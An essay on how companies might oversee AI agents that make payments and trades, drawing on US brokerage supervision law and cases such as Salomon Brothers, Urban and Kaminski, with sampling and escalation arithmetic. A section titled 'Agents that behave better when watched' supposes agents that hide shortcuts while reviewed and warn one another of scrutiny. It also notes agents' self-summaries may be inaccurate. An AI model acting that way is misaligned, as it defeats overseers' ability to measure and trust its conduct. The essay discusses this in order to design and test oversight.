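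One confirmed payment to an unverified account could be enough to trigger closer review, because a single case may cost $40,000. For lesser errors, such as a wrong invoice number, the company might wait for three in a working week's sample of 100 payments. If the normal error rate is 0.5%, this threshold would be reached by chance about once every 70 weeks. If the rate rose to 5%, the company would detect the increase within a week about 88% of the time. A threshold of two errors would detect increases more often, but it would be reached by chance about once every 11 weeks.

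An unusual number of alerts should also prompt human review, even before anyone has confirmed an error. A&O Shearman's *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $4.2 Million For Anti-Money Laundering, Identity Theft Prevention* (2026) reports that FINRA imposed the fine in November 2026, partly because the firm failed to investigate one account in good time. The account had set off nearly 13,000 alerts for possible manipulative trading in about 18 months, or about 24 a day. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. A rule that sent any account with ten times the usual number of alerts to a senior reviewer would have singled this one out quickly, though the reviewer would still have had to act.

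Once the trigger goes off, reviewers check every payment by all 40 agents before release. They also look back over the 20,000 payments the agents made in the previous ten days. If 5% of those went to accounts whose details had recently changed, the reviewers would start with these 1,000 payments.

Before reviewers went back to sampling its payments, the repaired configuration would have to pass the stored test for the original fault and then make 4,000 payments without an error, which takes two days. By the rule of three, an error-free run of that length puts a 95% upper bound of 0.075% on the error rate. If an error occurred, the configuration would be repaired again and the count would restart. If the agents passed, reviewers would read 10% of payments for ten days before going back to 1%.

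| Stage, if the repair takes one day | Payments reviewed | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|
| Look back at changed accounts | 1,000 | 50 |
| Full review for three days | 6,000 | 300 |
| 10% sample for ten days | 2,000 | 100 |
| Total | 9,000 | 450 |

Ordinary sampling would have taken 13 hours over the same 13 days. At $50 an hour, the escalation costs $22,500, which is less than one fraudulent payment. The same effort would be hard to justify for an agent that writes meeting notes.

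A clean sample can miss a rare fault. This one would miss a fault that affects one payment in 10,000 about two times in three. To show with the same confidence that a bad payment occurs no more than once in 100 days, reviewers would need to check 600,000 payments and find no faults, which would take 300 days of full review. The company can therefore go back to sampling for wrong invoice numbers, but it should keep checking every payment to a recently changed account. At 100 such payments a day, that permanently adds five hours of work a day.

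The company should also track errors per item reviewed rather than total errors, because closer review finds more errors even if the agents' error rate stays the same. At a rate of 0.5%, reviewers who check 20 payments a day find one error every ten days, while reviewers who check all 2,000 find ten a day. If the company counted total errors, the agents would appear to have become 100 times worse, and it might never release them from closer review. The error rate should include only items chosen at random or reviewed when every item was checked.

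Staffing is also a constraint. Full review of the payments takes 100 hours a day, or 13 of the 32 reviewers. The other 19 could still sample about 0.6% of the fleet's actions. If a second configuration of the same size needed full review at the same time, only six reviewers would be left, and they could sample about 0.2%. A third would require more reviewers than the company has. This is a realistic danger because a shared database or model update can set off several triggers at once. The rule should therefore name the agents that must stop work when there aren't enough people to review them.

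### Agents that behave better when watched

A more fundamental objection is that full review may change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. An agent that can tell it is being reviewed might follow every procedure for 4,000 payments, pass the test, and go back to its shortcuts once the company withdraws its reviewers.

FINRA expects a broker to acknowledge a plan for closer supervision in writing, so he knows he is being watched. Brokerage firms largely welcome any effect this has on his behavior. Even if he behaves well only because he is watched, customers benefit while the plan lasts, and he may want to avoid another one. A company that runs AI agents needs its review to produce an accurate estimate of how they will behave later, so it has less reason to tell them they are under review.

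The company can usually avoid telling agents that they are under closer review. Reviewers can work from copies of the log, and the agents need no access to the review schedule. An agent might notice the delay if its payments are held for approval, so the company could hold every payment for the same length of time, whether or not anyone reads it. The company should also keep the agents from passing messages to one another, because one that worked out it was under review could warn the rest, much as OpenAI's agents shared discoveries on their message board.

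The company could test for concealment by telling a random half of the agents that reviewers will read all their work, telling the others nothing, and then reading everything from both halves. A lower error rate among the agents that were told would show that they respond to scrutiny, and the company would then have to treat clean results as weak evidence whenever agents knew they were under review. If the rates were the same, the objection would be weaker for that configuration and kind of work, though an agent might still recognise scrutiny from clues that the experiment didn't vary.

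The objection is also weaker for accidental errors, since an agent that misreads a date on an invoice will misread it whether or not anyone is watching. The objection matters most for deliberate shortcuts and concealment, where a company should rely more on permissions that the agent can't exceed and less on a good record.

### A trial of escalation

Comparing agents before and after escalation would not show that escalation works. Companies escalate after an unusually bad week, and the next week would often be better by chance. Repairs to the agent would also take effect at the same time as the extra review, so the company couldn't tell which had helped.

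In a better trial, each time a configuration set off the trigger, the company would repair the fault and then choose at random between two plans. It would spend the 450 hours either on full review of that configuration, as in the example, or on extra random samples across the whole fleet. Under both plans, the company would still check individually any payment that could do serious damage, so the trial would not expose suppliers to a known risk of fraud.

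Independent auditors would later examine a large random sample of the fleet's actions from each period, without knowing which plan was in force. They would count the errors that took effect and record serious ones separately. If fewer errors got through when reviews were aimed at agents with a bad record than when they were spread evenly, aiming them would be the better use of reviews. If there were no difference, using the record would add little, even if it predicted errors well.

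The trial would need many separate escalations, because their number matters more than the number of payments. The usual calculation requires about 23,500 independent payments under each plan to distinguish an error rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1%, and the 40 agents would make that many in 12 days. But those payments would all come from one configuration, and a difference between two configurations could easily be due to something other than the review. One company might take years to accumulate a few dozen escalations, but several companies could pool theirs if they agreed on the trigger and on what counts as an error.

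Brokerage firms could run a similar trial without leaving any risky broker unsupervised. Every heightened supervision plan would include FINRA's four minimum elements, and firms would choose at random which brokers also receive one of the optional extras, such as having someone read all of a broker's customer emails. Complaints take years to arrive, so FINRA would have to track brokers as they change firms, which its registration records already allow.

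## What counts as reasonable supervision when a violation gets through?

When selective review misses a violation, regulators can penalise the firm for its supervision, and sometimes the supervisor personally, only if that supervision was unreasonable.

### The statutory charge and its defence

The Securities Exchange Act made supervisors at brokerage firms directly liable for failing to supervise, which neither the common law of agency nor company law had done (Fanto, 2021). The present provisions date from 1964. SEC Commissioner Roberts said in a 1992 speech, *Failure to Supervise Liability for Legal and Compliance Personnel*, that the SEC had asked Congress for power to proceed against individuals and for penalties milder than suspending or revoking a firm's registration.

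Section 15(b)(4)(E) of the Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*, applies to a firm that has "failed reasonably to supervise" another person who commits a violation, if that person is "subject to his supervision". Section 15(b)(6) extends the charge to individuals associated with a firm. The SEC can censure either, restrict their activities or suspend them for up to 12 months. It can also revoke a firm's registration or bar an individual from the industry. It must find the penalty to be in the public interest, but need not prove that the supervisor failed deliberately or knew about the violation.

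The statute provides a defence with two conditions, and a supervisor must meet both:

- The firm had procedures, and a system for applying them, that "would reasonably be expected to prevent and detect" such a violation "insofar as practicable".
- The supervisor reasonably carried out the duties that the procedures imposed, and had no reasonable cause to believe that anyone was ignoring them.

A supervisor can therefore lose the defence through either the firm's poor procedures or their own carelessness. Under the statute's wording, the SEC must still show that the supervision was unreasonable even if the defence fails.

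The words "insofar as practicable" allow selective review, but the procedures must be suited to preventing violations as well as detecting them. Sampling finished work can only prevent violations from being repeated, so a firm that relied on it alone could struggle to meet this requirement if it could easily have checked the riskiest actions beforehand.

### How a charge under Rule 3110 differs

Rule 3110 requires the firm to have a reasonably designed system, whether or not anyone it supervises commits a violation.

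| | Section 15(b)(4)(E) and (b)(6) | Rule 3110 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced by | SEC | FINRA |
| Main subject | Supervision of a person who committed a violation | The firm's system and procedures |
| Needs a violation by a supervised person | Yes | No, on its wording |
| Defence written into the text | Two conditions | None |

An SEC administrative law judge applied the statutory requirement in a case against Hoffman, a broker, and Montgomery, his firm's chief compliance officer. The judge found that Hoffman had not committed fraud and therefore rejected the charge that Montgomery had failed to supervise him.

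FINRA's settlements are consistent with the broader reading of its rule. FTF News describes one over a firm's failure to maintain a reasonably designed system for approving customers' options accounts. But a settlement is an agreement, so other firms can't rely on it as a ruling. In *WTFC v. SEC*, discussed in Gould, a federal appeals court upheld penalties, some of them for poor supervision under the predecessor to Rule 3110. The firm had also sold unregistered securities, so the case did not test whether the supervision charge could stand alone.

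Firms asked FINRA for something closer to the statutory defence. In 2013 one commenter proposed that examiners presume a firm's procedures acceptable if they were documented and reasonable for the firm's business, customer contact and disciplinary history. Albrecht declined on FINRA's behalf, saying that firms remain responsible for designing procedures that suit them.

### Arthur Huff and the missing account

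Arthur Huff joined the compliance department of the brokerage firm PaineWebber in July 1979 as its senior principal for options. The department had already looked into Dennis Greenman, a salesman in Miami, and considered its concerns resolved. The department's director gave Huff the Greenman file along with many others, and told him to keep track of Greenman's activities and follow up on any questions. Huff monitored the accounts selectively, according to Feldman, in *In the Matter of Arthur James Huff*.

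Greenman was trading options without his customers' permission and losing their money. He diverted their real account statements and printed false ones, which generally showed gains of 5 to 7% a month. Markun (1987), in *In the Matter of Arthur James Huff*, the initial decision by the administrative law judge, describes several warnings that reached Huff:

- A stock exchange asked about some of Greenman's option orders. Huff's reply listed five customer accounts, all with post office boxes as addresses, and three of them shared a box.
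- A man named May said that he had a profitable account with Greenman, but Huff could find no account in his name. Huff telephoned him for a couple of minutes and did not ask for the account number.
- In April 1980 Huff calculated that 24 of Greenman's 25 accounts had lost more than $7.6 million between them. No customer had complained to him.

Huff and the director sent a colleague to question Greenman but did not verify the answers. Greenman resigned in May and continued the fraud at another firm. Markun found that Huff had failed reasonably to supervise both Greenman and Philip Huber, the Miami branch manager.

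The SEC's commissioners dismissed the case against Huff in 1991 but split evenly over the reason (SEC, 1991). Breeden and Roberts thought Huff's supervision "less than exemplary" but reasonable in the circumstances. Lochner and Schapiro thought Greenman was not subject to Huff's supervision, because Huff had too little control over him. All four agreed that Huber's poor supervision was not itself a "violation", so the SEC could not penalise Huff for failing to supervise Huber.

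Roberts later explained that he and Breeden had relied on the limited scope of Huff's duties. Huff had not investigated fully, but he had examined the customers' records himself and recommended that the firm fire Greenman. In Markun's less flattering account, Huff suggested that the firm consider dismissal, and the director replied that they needed more information.

Huff's case gives limited support to selective review, because neither opinion depended on a finding that Huff had monitored enough accounts, and neither had a majority. Roberts found the two opinions hard to reconcile. The case does show that a tribunal may judge a supervisor by the job the firm gave him, even after a large loss.

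### Stephen Voss and the trades he could understand

John Broumas, a customer short of money, used accounts at several brokerage firms to trade shares with himself. The selling account received cash on the next business day, while the buying account had five business days to pay, so he could use the money in between. The court that later reviewed the case compared this to cheque-kiting, which exploits the time a bank takes to clear a cheque.

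The SEC found that Broumas's broker, Sharon Graham, had aided the fraud, and that Stephen Voss had failed reasonably to supervise her. Both asked a federal appeals court to overturn the SEC's order, but the court upheld both findings in August 2000, in an opinion by Garland (*Graham v. Securities & Exchange Commission*). According to *Failing to Stop Wash Sales and Matched Orders Leads to Disciplinary Proceedings*, Graham and her supervisors were able to infer the scheme over time. Graham argued in her defence that her supervisor had approved the trades.

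Good written procedures could not have protected Voss on those facts, because the statutory defence also requires a supervisor to carry out his duties reasonably. Voss owned the firm and was its president, so he had the power to stop the trading, whereas Huff had to persuade other people to act.

### Red flags and neglected procedures

Written procedures can count against a supervisor who doesn't follow them. PaineWebber's manuals required branch managers to open incoming mail and to confirm with customers any cheque that a broker delivered by hand. Huber let Greenman open his own mail and regularly deliver cheques without confirmation. He also let Greenman send the letters asking customers to confirm their trading results, and Greenman forged the replies. Markun found that Huber had failed reasonably to supervise. Huber had already settled with the SEC, accepting a 60-day suspension and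 a bar on supervisory work.

Supervisors must also follow up on what they find, within the limits of their authority. Roberts contrasts two cases. Louis Trujillo, an administrative manager, made mistakes but tried diligently to tell his branch manager that a broker needed discipline. Only the branch manager had actual control, and the SEC found Trujillo's conduct reasonable. At First Albany, a compliance officer told a branch about possible problems but never checked whether it had corrected them. The SEC found the officer's supervision unreasonable.

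An investigation may be inadequate too. The brokerage firm Wedbush conducted two investigations after warnings about one of its brokers, according to JD Supra's *Wedbush Learns That It's Not Enough*. The firm did not define what either would cover or how staff should report the results, and the SEC could not tell what, if anything, had reached management. A company that escalates an AI agent's alert to a manager could repeat this mistake if nobody records what the manager decided.

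### Whether the law reaches an AI agent

Neither the statute nor Rule 3110 mentions AI agents. No tribunal appears to have decided whether an AI agent can be a supervised person under either, so the main guide is the wording of the statute and the rule.

Rule 3110 requires a firm to supervise "each associated person", a phrase that fits an AI agent badly. But FINRA also requires the firm to have procedures for "the types of business in which it engages", which supports FINRA's technology-neutral approach. The firm's duties to review all its securities transactions and to look for insider trading and manipulation don't depend on who or what placed the trades. The rule defines the second duty by the account in which a trade takes place.

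The rule requires a named supervisor only for registered persons, so a firm could name a principal for its trading business and still leave nobody clearly in charge of a particular AI agent.

The statute fits AI agents less well because it requires "another person" who commits a violation. Congress wrote "natural person" elsewhere in the same section when it meant only human beings, so "person" alone can include companies, but extending it to software would be a much bolder reading.

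If an agent is not a person, a failure-to-supervise charge needs a human being or a company that committed the violation. This is easy to establish when a broker tells an agent to buy unsuitable funds for customers. The agent is the broker's tool, and the SEC can ask whether anyone reasonably supervised the broker. The charge is harder to bring if the agent departs from sensible instructions and no employee breaks a rule, because the error may then be the firm's own act. The SEC might charge the firm with the violation itself, but there may be no other person whom a manager failed to supervise.

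The SEC's case over the brokerage firm Penson shows one way to connect a firm's violation to a manager. The SEC alleged that Penson had broken trading rules, that two employees had wilfully helped it do so, and that Charles Yancey had failed to supervise those employees. A judge cleared Yancey of that charge in 2015. The charge required the two employees to have committed violations of their own, but someone who carelessly gave an AI agent the wrong permissions may not have wilfully helped the firm break the law.

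The commissioners' view of Huber adds another obstacle. If poor supervision is not itself a violation, an overseer does not commit one merely by reviewing an agent's trades badly. The overseer's manager would then have failed to supervise someone who had not broken the law. This argument extends the reasoning in Huff's case to facts the SEC has not considered.

A tribunal might resist this result because it would let a firm reduce its managers' exposure by replacing brokers with software. Roberts describes the law's purpose as protecting the public from wrongful acts by brokerage employees. In its 1992 report on Salomon Brothers, the SEC took a broad view of who counts as a supervisor, but it too referred to the conduct of an "employee". Congress could settle the point by amending the statute to cover violations committed through automated systems under a person's control.

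Fraud under the SEC's Rule 10b-5 requires intent or recklessness. If an AI agent sends a false statement that no employee knew about or recklessly allowed, it is unclear whether there was a fraud that supervision should have prevented. Rule 3110 would still apply to the firm's supervisory system.

### Flexibility against hindsight

A flexible standard lets a tribunal consider what a supervisor could actually do. A fixed rule requiring every supervisor to stop a suspicious broker would have been unfair to Trujillo, who lacked the authority to do so, while a rule protecting anyone who reported a concern would have been too lenient on the officer at First Albany.

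Critics object that supervisors learn what was reasonable only after something has gone wrong. The law firm Paul Hastings complains that regulators judge reasonableness subjectively and with hindsight. Catalano argues that the SEC abandoned the statute's framework, which protected firms with sound programmes, and now judges, often arbitrarily, how supervisors reacted to wrongdoing. JD Supra's *What Does It Take to Make the SEC Happy* makes a similar complaint about a $1 million settlement over two firms' checks on unregistered securities. It describes the checks as quite thorough at times and suggests that the SEC was "guided more by 20-20 hindsight than by established law".

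The statutory defence should limit hindsight, because it depends on what someone could reasonably have expected the procedures to do. That test is hard to apply once everyone knows about the fraud. Huff saw Greenman's file among many others, whereas Markun read about the warnings in a case devoted to them. But some of Markun's criticism doesn't depend on hindsight, because losses of $7.6 million without a single complaint were strange at the time, and the colleague Huff sent to Miami was worried about them.

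The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. An administrative law judge and four commissioners considered Huff's conduct and gave three different accounts of why he was or wasn't liable. Kelley Drye's *Doing the Right Thing Finally Pays Off for General Counsel of Broker-Dealer* reports that an evenly divided SEC dismissed the charges in the later Urban case, which left the judge's earlier ruling "of no effect". A supervisor deciding how many agent actions to review can learn very little from either case.

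Agent logs could reduce hindsight bias if they preserve exactly what a reviewer saw. A tribunal could ask experienced reviewers to examine the disputed item mixed in with ordinary ones, without telling them which one caused harm. If most of them cleared it, the original reviewer's mistake would look more reasonable.

### A harmful trade outside the sample

Suppose a brokerage firm's AI agents place 10,000 trades a day for customers. A principal reviews every trade above $250,000 and a random 100 of the rest. One agent puts $60,000 of a retired customer's savings into a high-risk fund, although her file says she wants a steady income, and she loses $20,000. Assume the trade breached the firm's duty to act in her best interest. No rule flagged the trade, and the random sample did not include it.

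The miss alone is weak evidence against the principal, because the sample had about a 99% chance of missing any particular trade. Investigators then find that the same fault caused ten such trades a day for 20 days. The principal reviewed 2,000 randomly chosen trades in that time. A sample of that size would include two of the bad trades on average and had about a 14% chance of including none.

Her review records are therefore the first thing to check. If her sample contained none of the bad trades and she read it properly, it is hard to fault her own conduct. If it contained two of them and she cleared both without opening the customers' files, she probably did not carry out her duties reasonably. If she reported them to the head of trading, who alone could stop the agents, her position would be closer to Trujillo's, though she would still have to follow up, which the officer at First Albany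 failed to do.

The firm's selection rule should be examined separately, because it selects trades by size, regardless of the customer. Suppose the agents buy high-risk funds for cautious customers only 40 times a day. At three minutes each, a person could check all of these trades in two hours, so checking them would clearly have been practicable. If there were 4,000 a day, the same checks would take 200 hours, but software could compare each fund's risk with the customer's stated aims before the agent traded. The firm would have a better defence if it had tested its rule, recorded why it chose $250,000, and had no earlier complaints about such trades. If software had flagged the trade but the alert was waiting in a backlog, the firm would have to explain why it had let the backlog grow.

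The cause of the fault could decide whether the statute applies to the principal. If a broker had told the agents to favour the fund because it paid him more, he would be a person who committed a violation, and the SEC could ask who supervised him. If the fault came from a model update that no employee had reason to suspect, the principal could argue that no supervised person had committed a violation. No tribunal appears to have ruled on that argument.

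FINRA could charge the firm under Rule 3110 without resolving that issue. If the firm had never considered whether cautious customers' trades needed closer review, FINRA could argue that its supervisory system was not reasonably designed. It could make the same argument even if the customer had profited from the fund.

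## Does personal liability keep supervisors attentive?

The SEC can fine, suspend or bar a supervisor personally, and supporters of that power hope the threat makes supervisors watch more closely. The best-known case suggests that supervisors must also act on what they notice. In April 1991 four senior people at Salomon Brothers, a large bond dealer, learned that a trader had broken the rules of a government auction, but they put no limits on him for more than two months.

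### Salomon Brothers and the false bid

In 1991, the US Treasury limited each bid at a given yield in its debt auctions to 35% of the amount on sale. On February 21 it auctioned $9 billion of five-year notes, so the largest permitted bid was $3.15 billion. Paul Mozer, who ran Salomon's government trading desk, bid that much for the firm. He then bid the same amount in the name of each of two customers, without their knowledge. Salomon got 56.7% of the notes, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of John H. Gutfreund* (1992). Mozer had a clerk write tickets for fictitious sales from the customers to Salomon, and told the clerk to hold back the confirmations that would have alerted the customers.

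The scheme began to surface by chance. Mercury Asset Management, one of the customers, had an affiliate that bid in the same auction, and in April the Treasury wrote to Mercury that it would count the two as one bidder in future. Mozer, who received a copy, told Mercury that a clerk had made an error and asked it to keep the matter quiet. On April 24 he showed the letter to his supervisor, John Meriwether, and admitted to one false bid, which he claimed was his only one.

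Meriwether told Mozer that his conduct was career-threatening, and the next morning took the matter to Thomas Strauss, Salomon's president, and Donald Feuerstein, its chief legal officer. The three met the chairman and chief executive, John Gutfreund, the following week. Feuerstein said that the bid was a criminal act and that they should report it, although they probably had no legal duty to. All four apparently left believing that Strauss or Gutfreund would tell the government. Nobody discussed investigating Mozer or limiting what he could do.

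Each man expected someone else to do the rest. Meriwether believed he had passed the matter to his superiors, and Strauss believed Meriwether and Feuerstein would deal with it. Feuerstein expected the government to tell Salomon how to investigate. Gutfreund relied on the other three. Meanwhile, Mozer submitted more unauthorised bids on April 25, the day of the first meeting, and on May 22. In June, Gutfreund met Treasury officials to discuss the May auction but did not mention the February bid. Salomon told the government about it in August, after lawyers it had hired to examine the May auction found more false bids.

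Salomon and its parent company paid $290 million. The SEC did not accuse the executives of taking part in the fraud, but found that three of them had failed reasonably to supervise Mozer. They settled without admitting or denying the findings:

| | Penalty | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Gutfreund | $100,000 | Agreed never again to be chairman or chief executive of a regulated securities firm |
| Strauss | $75,000 | Six-month suspension |
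| Meriwether | $50,000 | Three-month suspension |

The SEC thought the executives should at least have had someone question the clerk and read the records of the February auction, which would have revealed the second false bid. In the meantime, they could have kept Mozer away from customers' bids or had someone verify each one. Meriwether was right to report the matter to his superiors, but he remained Mozer's direct supervisor until someone told him otherwise. Strauss and Gutfreund could evidently restrain Mozer when they wanted to, since they told him to bid less aggressively in late June, after press reports about the May auction.

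Congress had made supervisors personally liable decades earlier, but these four still did not act. However, if a manager elsewhere suspended a trader for fear of the SEC, that would not appear in any enforcement case, so one failure is weak evidence of how often the threat works.

### Feuerstein and the test of control

Feuerstein was not Mozer's direct supervisor, and the SEC did not charge him. It used his conduct to explain when a lawyer or compliance officer becomes a supervisor under the statute. That depends on whether the person has enough "responsibility, ability or authority to affect the conduct of the employee", regardless of job title.

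According to the SEC, Feuerstein met this test once the executives brought him in to help decide how to respond. He had directed the firm's response to misconduct before, and they relied on him to do so. He repeatedly urged Gutfreund and Strauss to report the false bid. But he did not start an inquiry, recommend limits on Mozer, or tell the compliance department, which reported to him, about the bid.

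The SEC said that a person in his position could direct an investigation, recommend restrictions, and check that they were in place. If management still failed to act, the next steps might include going to the board, resigning or telling regulators. That is a lot to ask of an adviser. The test is also broad because either ability or authority is enough, and someone may be able to influence an employee without having any authority over him.

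### Theodore Urban and the broker he could not remove

Theodore Urban was general counsel and head of compliance at the brokerage firm Ferris, Baker Watts. In 2003 the firm hired Stephen Glantz, a broker who soon ranked among its biggest producers and later pleaded guilty to securities fraud. *In the Matter of Theodore W. Urban* (2010), by SEC administrative law judge Brenda Murray, describes what followed.

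The firm split responsibility for Glantz between a branch manager and the head of institutional sales, but Glantz testified that the head of institutional sales had refused the job. Louis Akers held the real power. His retail department brought in at least 70% of the firm's revenue, and the chief executive deferred to him. Akers openly despised the compliance staff and once, in front of branch managers, compared its director to a member of the Third Reich.

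Urban's staff raised concerns about Glantz within five months of his arrival. Urban visited the branch and spoke to the managers, who repeatedly assured him that they were supervising Glantz. In December 2004 compliance staff called some of Glantz's customers and found that they knew little about the trades in their accounts. Within days Urban recommended that the firm dismiss Glantz. Akers refused and promised to supervise Glantz himself, but did not.

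The SEC's enforcement staff argued that Urban should have gone to the board and, if that failed, resigned and told regulators. They asked for financial penalties and a bar on supervisory work. Murray found that Urban had none of the usual powers of a supervisor, but that precedent obliged her to call him one. People in most parts of the firm treated his advice as authoritative, and he had dealt with Glantz on behalf of the firm's credit committee. She agreed with expert witnesses on both sides that the Salomon test, taken literally, would give Glantz a great many supervisors.

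She then dismissed the case, finding that Urban had acted reasonably. In her view, going to the chief executive or the board would have been futile because neither would have overruled Akers. She added that Urban was the only manager who had tried to deal with Glantz. Of the managers who were undeniably Glantz's supervisors, only Akers's deputy had been called to account.

The case produced no ruling that anyone could rely on. Only two of the five commissioners took part in the appeal, and they disagreed, as the SEC's *In the Matter of Theodore W. Urban* (2012) records. Their split ended the proceeding but left neither of Murray's findings in effect, the one that worried compliance staff or the one that cleared Urban. It remained unclear whether giving influential advice makes someone a supervisor, and whether an adviser must take a complaint to a board that will ignore it. Bressler's *Financial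 Institutions Law Alert* observes that the cases of the following decade mostly involved egregious facts, and that the North case, described below, did not require close analysis of when a compliance officer becomes a supervisor.

Urban's experience also gives cynical advisers a reason to avoid hearing about problems at all. The SEC criticised Feuerstein for standing by, but Urban intervened and still spent years under investigation and then on trial.

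### Dennis Kaminski and 597 unread transactions

Failures in routine review are different, because the question is usually whether anyone did the work. Dennis Kaminski was an executive vice president of Mutual Service Corporation, a brokerage that sold many variable annuities (insurance contracts whose value depends on investments). After regulators penalised the firm in 2001 for supervising these sales badly, it created a daily report called the Red Flag Blotter, which listed transactions with warning signs, such as a customer over 70 or a purchase worth more than 15% of the customer's net worth.

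On an average day the report contained 30 to 45 transactions and took at least three hours to review. In 2004 the compliance department's staff fell from its usual 17 or so to about 12 in January, and to six examiners by the end of the year. Meanwhile the firm was buying other businesses, and a separate regulatory project required the department to send out about 85,000 claim forms. Michael Poston, who ran the department, repeatedly warned Kaminski in writing and asked for more people. Applicants refused even to meet with the firm once they heard the salary.

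In mid-March the firm stopped reviewing the report. In May, Kaminski and his colleagues showed regulators copies of it without mentioning that nobody was reading it. When reviews resumed in June, 597 transactions were waiting, and Poston told the reviewer to ignore them. Kaminski later assigned the work to a marketing employee who lacked the required licence and backdated his reviews to make them look timely.

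Kaminski denied ordering the suspension, but the hearing panel did not believe him. On appeal within NASD, FINRA's predecessor, his penalty became an 18-month suspension from the industry and a $50,000 fine. The SEC upheld that penalty in *In the Matter of the Application of Dennis S. Kaminski* (2011).

At the normal pace of four to six minutes a transaction, the backlog would have taken roughly 40 to 60 hours to review. Even if the real figure were twice that, one qualified person could have cleared it in a few weeks. Kaminski had the seniority to press for that time, or for slower growth until the firm could provide it. The SEC agreed with NASD that he had failed "to limit the firm's activities when resources were not made available". That duty comes close to the workload cap that Reid and colleagues propose for AI agents, although a regulator applied it to one person after the event.

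The case also complicates the idea that liability deters neglect. Kaminski had taken part in the 2001 settlement, so he knew that regulators cared about these reviews, yet he responded to pressure partly by hiding the gap from them. Backdating likewise made the record look better without making the reviews happen any earlier. Critics of liability would predict this behavior, although nobody established that fear of personal penalties motivated it.

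### Thaddeus North and the emails he was meant to read

Thaddeus North was chief compliance officer of Southridge Investment Group, a firm with about 50 registered representatives. According to FINRA (2017), he was responsible for reviewing all of the firm's electronic communications, so it would be hard to argue that he was only an adviser. FINRA found that he had neither set up a reasonable system for the review nor carried it out adequately, and that he had failed to report a colleague's relationship with a person legally disqualified from the industry.

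The fines came to $40,000, half for inadequate email review. North was also suspended from senior and supervisory roles for 30 business days and then for two months. The SEC unanimously upheld the result in October 2018, and a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, left it in place two years later in *Thaddeus North v. SEC*. The court cited the SEC's finding that "clear red flags" should have led North to inquire about the relationship.

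Compliance officers read the SEC's opinion closely for what it meant for their own liability. *Thaddeus North and CCO Liability* (Cornelius, 2019) describes an SEC official reassuring a room full of compliance officers by citing the opinion's statement that regulators should generally not second-guess judgements made in good faith. *SEC Sheds Light On Compliance-Related Liability* (Barrentine, 2018) highlights a passage about chief executives, who must follow up on whether the compliance officer is doing the job. Firms should answer for failures if they lack "effective staffing, sufficient resources and a system of follow-up and review".

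North faced a second case over his work at another firm, Ocean Cross. He testified that he had lacked the time to tailor the written procedures fully. The firm's email archive recorded who had logged on to review messages (FINRA, 2017). Such records can show that a reviewer never opened an item, even if the reviewer signed off on it.

### The line FINRA drew in 2022

FINRA's Regulatory Notice 22-10, issued in March 2022, explains when FINRA will charge a chief compliance officer under Rule 3110. FINRA treats the role as advisory, so the officer is liable only if the firm has assigned them supervisory responsibilities, through its written procedures or otherwise, and they fail to carry out those responsibilities reasonably.

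Even then, FINRA weighs the circumstances. It is more likely to charge an officer who knew of several red flags and did nothing, or whose failure led to a violation that harmed customers or probably would have. It is less likely to do so if the firm provided too few staff or too little money, gave the officer too many competing duties, or defined the supervisory role badly. Raising such problems with senior management in good faith also counts in the officer's favour.

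North would be liable under this standard, because reviewing email was his assigned job. Urban might well have avoided liability, since his firm's procedures made branch managers the first level of supervision. But the SEC brought Urban's case under the statute, and FINRA's notice explains only how FINRA applies its own rule.

The SEC has been less definite. Peirce (2020), an SEC commissioner, said people still relied on a 2015 speech in which the agency's enforcement director identified three kinds of case: officers who joined in misconduct, misled the SEC, or showed a "wholesale failure" to do their job. She regarded the first as uncontroversial, but the third depends on when poor performance becomes a wholesale failure.

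A 2022 settlement drew very different responses. The SEC fined Jeffrey Kirkpatrick, compliance officer of an investment adviser, $15,000 and barred him from compliance and supervisory work for five years. A ThinkAdvisor commentary (2022) argued that there had been no material failure and that the order did not explain why his efforts were insufficient. Peirce (2022) pointed out that Kirkpatrick was also a principal of the firm, so he clearly had the authority to exercise substantial control over its compliance.

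### Whether the threat changes behaviour

The argument for personal liability draws on the failure at Salomon, where four people shared a duty and each could assume another was handling it. A named person who may lose their career has a reason to check. A penalty on the firm is a weaker reason because shareholders bear most of it, whereas an executive has to serve a six-month suspension personally.

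Liability may also help supervisors obtain resources. An overseer who could be held personally liable has reason to request staff in writing, and a manager who refuses knows the memo may become evidence. Poston's memos were very damaging evidence against Kaminski, but they did not secure the staff, and NASD's enforcement department charged Poston as well.

Critics reply that the threat of personal liability drives people away from the work. The New York City Bar Association (2023) reports that compliance officers still fear punishment for good-faith efforts, and suggests that this fear threatens the quality of their service. After the North decision, one compliance company predicted a chilling effect on the industry, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Ruling Against Southridge CCO Could Have Chilling Effect* (2018). A cautious officer might refuse a supervisory title, stay out of decisions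 about a risky broker, or escalate every decision to someone else.

The critics also worry that blame falls on whoever is nearest the failure. Passi and Singh fear the same for people who oversee AI agents, and Urban's case is a good example from outside AI. Kaminski's case is more mixed. Two compliance employees received the same 18-month suspension as he did, even though NASD's appeal body described them as fairly low in the chain of command. But they had been found responsible for falsifying records, and the appeal body had reduced their original penalty, a bar from the industry.

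The evidence for both arguments is thin. In Kaminski's case, the SEC wrote that sanctions should deter future misconduct and raise industry standards, but it did not measure whether they do. Reports that compliance officers are afraid show that they have noticed the threat, but not whether frightened officers read more carefully or how many good ones leave. The enforcement record can't settle the question either, because it consists of cases in which deterrence failed.

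Liability probably does the most good when the person can easily do what the law requires. North could have read more email, but Urban had no power to dismiss Glantz, and a larger penalty would not have given it to him.

### One person and 300 agents

Suppose a company makes one employee responsible for 300 AI agents that answer customers and issue refunds. It is unsettled whether the failure-to-supervise statute covers an AI agent's acts, but the Salomon test is still useful for judging whether holding her responsible would be fair.

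Her control depends first on whether she can stop an agent. If she can suspend one herself, she has the ability to affect its conduct. If she must ask an engineering manager who usually says no, she is closer to Urban. She may still legally be a supervisor, though, because Murray cites an earlier SEC decision that a person can be one even if someone more senior can overrule them. If her manager routinely overrides her decisions to stop an agent, she could therefore be blamed for conduct she has little control over. The company could avoid this by requiring anyone who restarts an agent against her advice to record the decision and take responsibility for it.

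She also needs to see what the agent has done. Salomon's executives accepted Mozer's word that he had submitted only one false bid, and the SEC said supervisors can't rely on employees' unverified statements. An agent's summary of its own work deserves the same caution. If the agent has issued one refund to the wrong account, she needs the full log, its earlier errors, and records it can't alter. Mozer was able to suppress the customers' confirmations, so the company should send refund notices from a system outside the agents' control.

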